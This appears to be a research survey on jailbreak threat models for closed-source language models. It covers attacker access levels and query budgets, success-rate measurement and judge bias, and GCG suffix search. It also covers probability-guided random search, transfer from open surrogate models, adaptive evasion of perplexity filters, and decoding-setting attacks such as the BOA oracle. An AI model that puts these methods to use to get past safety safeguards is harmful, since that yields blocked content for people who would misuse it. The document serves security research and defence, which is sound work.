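# Threat models for jailbreak attacks on closed-source language models under limited attacker access

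## What an attacker can see, change and spend

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block, such as a request for working malware. Many of the most widely used models are closed-source, which means the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, on its own servers. Outsiders reach the model through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send it text and get text back. An attacker therefore has less to work with than someone who has a copy of the weights. How much less depends on the provider's settings, and how far the attacker gets also depends on patience and money. Researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget.

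### How a served model answers a request

A language model learns refusal late in its training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual order in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of internet text. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of good answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of response that human raters preferred. The later stages curb harmful output, but they are added on top of what the model learned in the first stage, and a jailbreak is an attempt to reach that earlier learning.

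The application usually places a system prompt, which contains its own standing instructions, before the user's text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The decoding configuration controls the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Top-k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so in principle the same request always gets the same answer. At higher temperatures the same request may get a refusal on one call and an answer on the next.

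Many providers also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, responses or both. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, describe the trade-off between placing the classifier before the model and placing it after. A classifier before the model saves computation, because the model never processes a blocked prompt, but it has to assess the prompt without the response. In their tests, LlamaGuard 2, an open classifier from Meta, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had prepared against Llama 3 70B. A classifier after the model can use the response as well and detects more, but the provider has already used the computation needed to generate that response.

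### The four parts of a threat model

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Jailbreaks fall under the goal it calls misuse enablement, getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The capabilities it lists are query access and control over training data, documents the model will read, or the model itself. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything) through grey-box to black-box (little or nothing).

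That scheme has no separate heading for budget, though NIST does treat the number of queries as the main difficulty for black-box attacks on older predictive models, where recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. For jailbreaks, budget should have equal standing with the other headings, and many 2026 papers now specify it. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) gives a compact example. The attacker's goal is to find a prompt that makes the victim model fulfil a given harmful request. The attacker knows the request and is generally familiar with jailbreak techniques, but knows nothing of the victim's architecture, parameters, training data or alignment procedure. The attacker can send prompts, read the replies, and revise the prompts with the help of a second language model and an external evaluator. The budget is B queries to the victim. Calls to the second model and the evaluator do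 not count towards B, so an attacker can stay within budget and still spend a lot of money.

### Levels of access

From most access to least, an attacker may have:

1. The weights and gradients. With a copy of the model the attacker can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output, which is what gradient search relies on, and can also retrain the model outright.
2. Token probabilities. The provider returns numbers along with the text, so the attacker can see a refusal becoming less likely well before it disappears.
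3. Some control over generation: the decoding configuration, the system prompt, or the opening words of the reply, which the model then continues ("prefilling").
4. The text of the response and nothing else.
5. A bare signal that the system flagged the input or let it through.

The first of these is white-box access, and the last two are black-box by anyone's definition. People disagree about what to call the middle. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls access to token probabilities grey-box, as this report does. *SelfGrader* (2026) counts access to logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, as white-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls it black-box "with logits". Because the same information gets three different labels, a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the attacker had a score to optimize.

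For attacks on image classifiers and similar models, NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the attacker uses confidence scores to estimate a gradient, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label and has to probe the boundary between labels. A jailbreaker with text-only access is somewhere between the two. A refusal often includes an explanation or a partial answer that gives the attacker clues, but a block from a classifier may give none. *DoubtProbe* (2026) models this case by giving the attacker black-box access to the whole defended system. The attacker sees the final outcome, and the response if the system releases one, but none of the classifier's intermediate computations.

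The access an ordinary paying customer gets varies by provider and by month. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, its flagship public model in late 2026, is one example. Customers can write the system prompt, but they get an error if they try to prefill the reply, and the instructions tell them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, that earlier model, when served through Amazon's cloud, accepts a temperature of exactly 1.0 or none, accepts top-p only from 0.99 up to just below 1, and does not support top-k. These limits remove most of level 3 and leave the text, plus a little more than the bare signal of level 5. Anthropic's *migration guide* tells developers to check whether a response stopped because of a "refusal" and then to read a field giving the category, which an attacker can also read.

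Access also depends on who the user is. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that pass its verification programmes. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 ran safety classifiers that Mythos 5 did not have. An attacker who obtained a verified Mythos 5 account would therefore have faced less screening without needing a clever prompt. Few academic threat models cover this case.

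### Limited access can still be expensive

Several papers assume that an attacker with only black-box access can still be skilled and well resourced. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), who built a dataset of 114,000 jailbreak prompts and a method for scoring them, describe a pure black-box attacker who cannot see the target's system prompt or internals. This attacker may still use "substantial offline computational resources", including local language models and harmfulness classifiers, to refine a prompt before sending it.

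*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with strictly black-box access to a closed model that has rate limits and returns only final responses. The attacker also has full white-box access to an open model, called a surrogate, and reads its internal activations to find the words in a prompt that are most likely to trigger a refusal. This works because models tend to refuse similar things. When the researchers scored a common set of prompts by how strongly each model leaned towards refusing, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was high, often close to 0.90. With the search narrowed to those words, the attack got GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to answer 84% of harmful requests within 25 queries each. The method reduces the number of queries but requires more computing and a fair amount of engineering.

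Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power at every level of access, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much harder it makes an attack. This is standard practice in security research and seems right for judging defences. They point out that a cryptographer would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours. But under this assumption, one can't tell which attacks an amateur with little computing power could run in an afternoon.

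The attacker's resources therefore need separate columns. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting queries to the target first, because every black-box attack makes them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. Total computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is a poor substitute because outsiders generally cannot find out how many a closed model uses to produce an answer. But a query count leaves out the work on the attacker's side. Averaged over five target models, ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request and nests it in a scenario, needed 3.9 target calls per request and succeeded on 98.7% of requests within 100 calls. It needed so few because it may call the attacker's own model many times before it sends anything to the target. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the text, used no attacker model, averaged 42.5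 target calls and succeeded on 81.3% of requests. Which attack is more practical depends on whether the attacker is short of accounts or GPUs.

The money an attacker needs depends partly on these two, since providers bill for tokens and somebody has to pay for the GPUs, but the skill needed does not. Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans routinely beat the automated attacks, and they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants to recruit such experts. Often, though, only one person needs the skill, because others can reuse the attack. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that disguise a request as a programming task, dates from 2024. When He and colleagues tried all eight on the same five models, at least one got through for 90.7% of requests on average.

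Time and the risk of a ban are the constraints most specific to closed models. A rate limit stretches a thousand queries over hours or days. Providers also monitor for abuse, and Chen and colleagues point out that repeated failed attempts can get an account throttled or suspended. Each failure therefore puts the account at risk as well as using tokens. An attack that fails forty times before it succeeds is riskier for someone with one account under their own name than for someone with many stolen accounts. A query budget is a rough proxy for that risk.

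### How 2026 papers word "black-box"

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in security research), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and benchmarked 13 attacks and 5 defences. Their attacker wants to get harmful output with the least effort, using methods that work across many prompts, tasks and models. The black-box attacker can use only the API, but sees all responses, including refusals, and may keep adapting the prompt and use surrogate models. The white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters, gradients and architecture. Neither may see the training data, fine-tune the model or prefill the reply. Xu and colleagues set these limits because they want to study jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation of it.

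*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) describes its setting as "direct, black-box, single-turn". "Direct" means the attacker is the user and does not plant instructions in a web page or document. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrowest version of the threat model, written for an industry benchmark.

| Paper | What the attacker gets from the target | What the attacker may use elsewhere | What the paper leaves out |
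|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Responses and refusals, over repeated adaptive queries | Surrogate models | Training data, fine-tuning, prefilling |
| Luo and Han | Text only, no logits | Attacker models; prompts optimised on a surrogate | Multi-turn attacks, planted instructions |
| Maple and colleagues | One response to one prompt | Published and community-submitted techniques | Multi-turn attacks, images, agents, system-prompt extraction, poisoning, altered weights |
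| Hossain and colleagues | Responses, no system prompt | Local models and classifiers, heavy computing | Multi-turn attacks |
| Chen and colleagues | Final responses, under rate limits | An open model's internals | Any access to the target's internals |

A "single-turn" attack can involve more than one attempt. Luo and Han forbid their attacker a conversation but allow up to 80 separate tries at the same harmful request. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) limits access to the victim model more strictly. The attacker can send it each constructed prompt only once, with no follow-up, but can consult other models while constructing the prompt.

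"Black-box" describes the attacker's access, so the term can apply even when a model's weights are public. Maple and colleagues ran their benchmark on eight open-weight systems without giving the attacker access to the models' internals. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, which is still well below the rates above 80% reported elsewhere in this literature. Some of the gap surely comes from the threat model, because the attacker had a fixed list of known techniques and could not react to a refusal.

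The exclusions in Xu and colleagues' version fit some closed models better than others. Anthropic's current API blocks prefilling, as their version assumes. The exclusion of fine-tuning fits less well, since NIST lists public fine-tuning APIs among the ways an attacker may come to modify a model, and a provider that sells fine-tuning lets some customers do more than send prompts. Sources also differ on where to draw the line between grey-box and black-box attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* classifies a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses token log-probabilities, as grey-box, while the table of attacks in the SoK lists it as black-box with a surrogate.

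### Success rates, judges and feedback

Researchers usually measure jailbreak attacks by attack success rate (ASR). In the simplest version, they try the attack once on each harmful request in a list and report the share of requests the model complied with. ASR@N counts a request as a success if any of up to N attempts works.

An ASR of 31% is hard to interpret without knowing which settings the attacker controlled and how many tries they had. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example that uses no jailbreak technique. Chu and colleagues had earlier sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, and reported that 31% succeeded on one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model, but drew 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0 and counted a request as answered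 if any of the 50 complied. They got 83%. An attacker would need to set the temperature and make 50 calls per request to do the same, and a Claude Fable 5.2 customer could make the calls but not set the temperature.

The 83% is not far below the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for the best of 17 real jailbreak methods on that model. The comparison is a little rough because the two teams did not use an identical judge. Part of both figures also reflects the request list rather than the model's safeguards, since some of the "harmful" requests ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy plausibly forbids.

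The number of calls an attacker can make to the target can also change which attack works better. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that with 5 target calls per request, TAP, which uses a language model to grow and prune a tree of rewordings, had a higher success rate than Best-of-N (60.5% against 43.5%). With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0% against 91.5%. Results also depend on whether the attacker adapts to a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Against one of the 12, a protective prompt called RPO, a system that learned by trial and error succeeded in 98% of its attacks.

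All of these numbers depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response complied. Xu and colleagues show their judge the response and the original harmful request, but not the disguised prompt, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* has GPT-4 judge the response alone, which tests whether the text is unsafe but is a weaker test of whether it answers the request.

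Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, then the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first, the judge overcounts successful attacks (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 fit the numbers), so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it undercounts them (0.76 and 0.16), so the measured rate is 46%. The second system therefore looks safer, although both fail equally often. Maple and colleagues found a bias of this kind in practice, with safe responses tending to be marked as unsafe.

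Feedback is anything the target returns that the attacker uses to choose the next attempt. CipherChat, which writes the request in a cipher, can build its prompt without a reply from the target, whereas PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising a prompt in light of the last refusal, needs a reply before each revision. An attacker who uses feedback also needs a judge to assess it, and this judge can differ from the researcher's. When Chouldechova and colleagues picked the best of many responses with a separate scoring model and only then applied the official judge, the success rate dropped only modestly. Stopping the count at the first success, as He and colleagues do, assumes that the attacker can recognise that success. This is a fair assumption for a phishing email, but the attacker may need to be a chemist to find a correct synthesis route among 99 refusals and plausible wrong answers.

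## Gradient search on open weights and its transfer to closed models

PAIR uses the wording of a refusal as feedback. Optimisation-based attacks use finer feedback, a numerical score for each small change to a prompt, and keep the changes that score better. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023). GCG leaves the harmful request as written and searches for a suffix of about 20 tokens to add to it. The suffix usually reads as gibberish.

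### How GCG searches

GCG targets the first few words of the reply because a search needs a measurable goal, and the harmfulness of an answer is hard to measure. The target is an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that starts this way tends to go on to give the answer. Zou and colleagues explain that targeting a complete harmful answer would rule out other answers that serve the attacker just as well, and would tie the suffix to one request. "Sure" alone would be too loose a target, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

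If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to y_H the tokens of the desired opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, s, y₁ … y_H−1)].

A lower loss means a more likely opening. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are some 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down as follows:

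1. It runs the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would change the loss.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position and draws 512 of these swaps at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 resulting prompts, computes the exact loss and keeps the best one.

After 500 rounds, the search has scored 256,000 candidates. The third step is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token. AutoPrompt, an older method, worked in nearly the same way but considered one position at a time. AutoPrompt got Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, to produce 25% of the target harmful strings exactly, while GCG got it to produce 88%.

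To get a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A single suffix worked on 98% of new requests to the 2023 model Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2 7B Chat, from the same year.

### What a text-only API withholds

Computing the gradient requires the weights, because the calculation works back through the whole network. Scoring a suffix requires only the probability that the model will begin its response with the target opening. An API that returns only text provides neither the gradient nor this probability. One suffix may make the opening a thousand times more likely than another, but if both get the same refusal, the attacker can't tell which to keep.

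In GCG, scoring the candidates seems to matter more than using the gradient to propose them. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG against an agent built on the open model Qwen3 4B, both in its standard form and with random proposals replacing the gradient-based ones. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. They tested prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads, so the comparison may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks.

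*Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents to improve GCG-style attacks. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that OpenAI built for screening prompts and responses, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing algorithm reached 50%. The new algorithms also worked on models they had not been developed on, but each suffix still had to be optimised using the weights of the model under attack. A provider that guards a closed model with an open classifier gives attackers the white-box access they need to run these attacks on the classifier.

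### Searching with token probabilities

OpenAI began returning token probabilities through its API in December 2023. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used these probabilities to search on closed models directly, without gradients. The attack puts the request into a hand-written template of rules and adds a 25-token suffix. At each step it changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps. For a difficult request, it starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

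On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone succeeded 28% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. On GPT-4o, the standard template never succeeded, and adding the search hardly helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time, and the search raised this to 100%. Most of the success on GPT-4o therefore came from manual prompt writing, which an attacker with text-only access could also do.

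The search depends on three things the provider controls. The API has to return probabilities, and in 2024 OpenAI's returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the template first had to get "Sure" into the top 20. The probabilities also have to be fairly stable. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and the probabilities still varied, which can make a useless change look like an improvement. Finally, the provider has to tolerate an account that may send thousands of near-identical harmful requests. Two earlier attacks extracted probabilities through a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, but both stopped working after OpenAI changed how the setting behaved.

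Anthropic did not return probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues sent Claude models a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4, using the same template and multiple restarts. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

### Surrogates and the early transfer results

That last attack relied on transfer, which is the only way to use GCG against a closed model. The attacker optimises a suffix on a surrogate and then tries it on the target. The attack succeeds only if the two models share a weakness, the suffix still works when the target splits it into different tokens, and the provider has not blocked it. But the attacker may need only one call to the target per request, so rate limits and bans matter much less.

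Zou and colleagues optimised their suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried up to four per request. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. (The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the two GPT models.) Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 8.0%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did well on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In one run, transfer improved for the first half of the 500 optimisation steps, then declined as the suffix overfitted to the two open models.

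Later papers reported lower success rates on GPT-4. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, recorded a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 for suffixes built on Vicuna. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reported 17% on GPT-4. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a failed attempt to reproduce the original GPT-4 figure and suggests that OpenAI had probably patched the model against these suffixes, which would mean that publishing a transferable suffix shortens the time it remains effective.

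In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why suffixes transfer. They optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Suffixes transferred best when they pushed the activations strongly away from refusal, and requests that triggered refusal only weakly were the easiest to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other.

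Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, which has the stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. If that pattern holds for larger models, suffixes will transfer less well when the target has stronger safety training than any open surrogate. Even a near-copy of the target may not be a good enough surrogate. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes optimised on a base model largely failed once the model had been fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

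### Transfer to newer models

Search methods have improved since 2023, but success still depends heavily on the target. *TAO-Attack* (2026) and *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) each optimised one suffix on an old open model and tried it on a range of others. Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, replaces GCG's single long search with ten short ones and continues the four most promising. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight Qwen3 8B as a stand-in for a closed model. Hofer and colleagues optimised their injections on Qwen3 4B, then tried them on seven other models.

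| Source | Surrogate | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43% with GCG, 81% with BOSS |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45% with GCG, 57% with BOSS |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B (open) | 6% with GCG, 7% with BOSS |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B (probably) | Qwen3 8B (open) | 15% and 6% on two benchmarks |
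| Hofer and colleagues (prompt injection) | Qwen3 4B | Larger Qwen3 models (open) | 22–36% |
| Hofer and colleagues (prompt injection) | Qwen3 4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–8% |
| Hofer and colleagues (prompt injection) | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are weak evidence about current models. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate on that model with their template and no search, and *TAO-Attack*'s suffix had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. The 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is more surprising, because that closed model dates from 2025, the surrogate dates from 2023, and the attack used one fixed suffix for all 200 test requests. However, Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and the 57% includes any requests it would have answered without a suffix. The same suffixes almost never worked on Gemma 7B, an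 open Google model from 2024, so neither a model's age nor whether its weights are closed predicts the outcome well.

Hofer and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most discouraging for an attacker, even though the team tested only injections that had worked on the surrogate. Transfer rates for jailbreaks could be higher, because a jailbreak only has to get an answer to a request, while an injection has to make the agent carry out a specific action with the right details. None of the targets in the table is newer than 2025.

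Ehghaghi and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which surrogate model they used to optimise the suffixes. The section on models names Tulu3-8B-DPO, but the results section, the tables and the captions of the transfer plots all name Qwen2.5 0.5B. The paper's efficiency scores, which measure success gained per unit of computing, support the smaller model. The transferred attack scored 4.9, while GCG applied directly to Tulu3-8B-DPO scored 1.0 despite succeeding more than three times as often. That is hard to explain unless the surrogate needed far less computing.

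The 15% figure may be too high for an unrelated closed model, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and Hofer and colleagues saw much better transfer within the Qwen family than outside it. On the other hand, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for only 10 steps, compared with 500 in the original paper, and a longer search might have found better suffixes. They think more computing would not have helped much, because success on the target rose quickly and then levelled off, but a plateau within 10 steps is weak evidence about what happens after 500.

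The surrogate approach also works with readable prompts, which may transfer better. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, found that PAIR's prompts from Vicuna transferred more readily than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The paper argues that readable prompts exploit weaknesses models share because they are trained on similar text. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 simulated conversations that had drawn the most harmful responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and replayed them word for word on closed models. On GPT-4o mini, 90% drew a response scoring at least 4 out of 5 for harm, compared with an average of about 16% on two Claude models. Success still depends on the target, but readable prompts avoid filters that catch gibberish.

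### Perplexity filters and attacks that adapt to them

A GCG suffix looks like nothing a person would write, and perplexity puts a number on this. A language model assigns each token in the prompt a probability given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_n,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_n)^(1/n).

Ordinary text scores low and gibberish scores high, so a provider can block any prompt above a threshold.

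The PAIR paper tested a perplexity filter, with the threshold set at the highest perplexity among the benchmark's plain requests. GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3% on Vicuna, from 57% to 1% on GPT-3.5 and from 4% to 0% on GPT-4. PAIR's success rate fell proportionally much less on Vicuna (88% to 81%) and GPT-4 (48% to 40%), but it dropped from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5. In all these tests, the attacker prepared the prompts against an undefended model and did not try to evade the filter, so the results are the best case for the defence.

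An attacker who knows about the perplexity filter can lower the prompt's average perplexity by adding predictable text. *AmpleGCG* (2024), which trains a model to generate suffixes, got past a perplexity detector by repeating the request in the prompt, while ordinary GCG had a 0% success rate.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) use a filter that scores only eight tokens at a time, which makes dilution much harder. They also replace the language model with a table of token-pair counts from a trillion tokens of public text. A token's probability is the number of times it follows the previous token in that text, divided by the number of times the previous token appears, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter needs no GPU, and anyone can check which pair of tokens caused a block.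 Their threat model requires every jailbreak to pass this filter, with the threshold set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

Even this lenient filter stopped nearly all prompts from ordinary GCG and from Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks by restricting GCG to replacements that passed the filter and random search to the 100,000 most common word pairs. GCG's average success rate over ten open models fell from 28% without a filter to 24% after adaptation, and random search's fell from 89% to 82%. The drop was larger on some models. On Llama 2 7B, random search fell from 82% to 63%. PAIR, which writes readable prompts to begin with, stayed at 13%.

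A perplexity filter is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can adapt and has a score to guide the search. The adapted GCG used the target's weights, the adapted random search used its token probabilities, and both could query the filter without limit. An attacker with text-only access to a closed model would have to prepare the suffix on a surrogate, guess how strict the provider's filter is, and find one string that both passes the filter and transfers.

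## Changing the decoding configuration

Gradient search and random search both edit the prompt. An attacker can instead leave the harmful request as it is and change how the software samples the reply from the model's probabilities. This can work because a model that refuses a request usually still assigns some probability to answering it.

### How a setting hides or exposes compliance

Suppose a model receives a harmful request, and its reply can begin with one of only four tokens: "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with a probability of 80%, "Sorry" with 14%, "Sure" with 4%, and "Here" with 2%. The model then has a 94% chance of starting a refusal and a 6% chance of starting to comply.

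Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_n^(1/T)).

Top-k and top-p then delete the less likely tokens and rescale what remains. The same four probabilities come out very differently under different settings.

| Setting | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Chance of a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
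| Temperature 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Temperature 2 | 55.6% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 3 | 81.6% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, top-p of 0.9 | 60.9% | 25.5% | 13.6% | 0% | 13.6% |

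Someone who tests this model with greedy decoding will see a refusal every time, and may well conclude that the model is safe on this request. At temperature 1, 50 calls to the same model would produce three compliant openings on average.

A top-p of 0.9 excludes the compliant openings, as greedy decoding does, because the two refusal tokens together have more than 90% of the probability. Raising the temperature to 2 makes it possible to sample "Sure" again, since the software usually applies temperature before the top-p cutoff. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probabilities, so a top-k of 3 would still keep one compliant token even if the two refusal tokens had 99.9% of the probability between them.

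The opening words of a reply don't always determine whether the model complies, since a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, and some replies begin with a refusal and then answer.

### Searching over settings

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can bypass safety training by searching over decoding settings. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites this work among several methods that are much less sophisticated than optimisation-based attacks. The attacker needs no gradients or clever wording, but must be able to set the generation parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model can do that, but the provider of a closed model decides whether its users can.

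Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, took a more systematic approach. They ask whether a model could produce a harmful answer at all under a given decoding configuration, and they call a procedure that answers this question a jailbreak oracle. For a model M, a prompt p, a configuration D and a judge J, the oracle looks for a response r such that

Pr(r | M, p, D) ≥ τ and J(p, r) = 1.

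The threshold τ has to shrink as the response gets longer, because the probability of any exact text falls with every added token. Lin and colleagues set τ to ε times the probability of a typical response of the same length. They estimated that probability from harmless prompts and used ε = 10⁻⁴ in most tests.

Checking every response is impossible. With ten candidates for each token, a 20-token reply already has 10²⁰ versions. Their system, BOA, searches selectively:

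1. It draws ten ordinary responses and stops if the judge counts any of them as a jailbreak.
2. If none succeeds, it treats the reply as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and ignores branches that fall below the threshold.
3. It generates up to ten continuations of each branch, 200 tokens ahead, and a judge model scores them. The branch with the best average score gets extended next.
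4. For the first 20 tokens of the reply, it chooses evenly among the permitted tokens, because refusals take up most of the probability there. After that it follows the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent.

BOA uses no gradients, but it reads token probabilities at every step and repeatedly restarts generation from partial replies it chooses. An attacker could run it on a closed model only if the API returned token probabilities and accepted prefilled replies. It is better suited to developers auditing their own models, which is also how Lin and colleagues present it.

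### What the oracle found

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on eight open models using 128 harmful requests without jailbreak wording, allowing ten minutes on Nvidia H100 GPUs for each request. They compared it with plain resampling, which drew responses until one succeeded or it had processed as many tokens as BOA. Both methods used each model's default settings, except on the Qwen 2.5 models, where Lin and colleagues chose settings closer to those of Qwen 3.

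| Model | Settings | Requests answered, resampling | Requests answered, BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Temperature 0.9, top-p 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
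| Llama 3.1 70B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |

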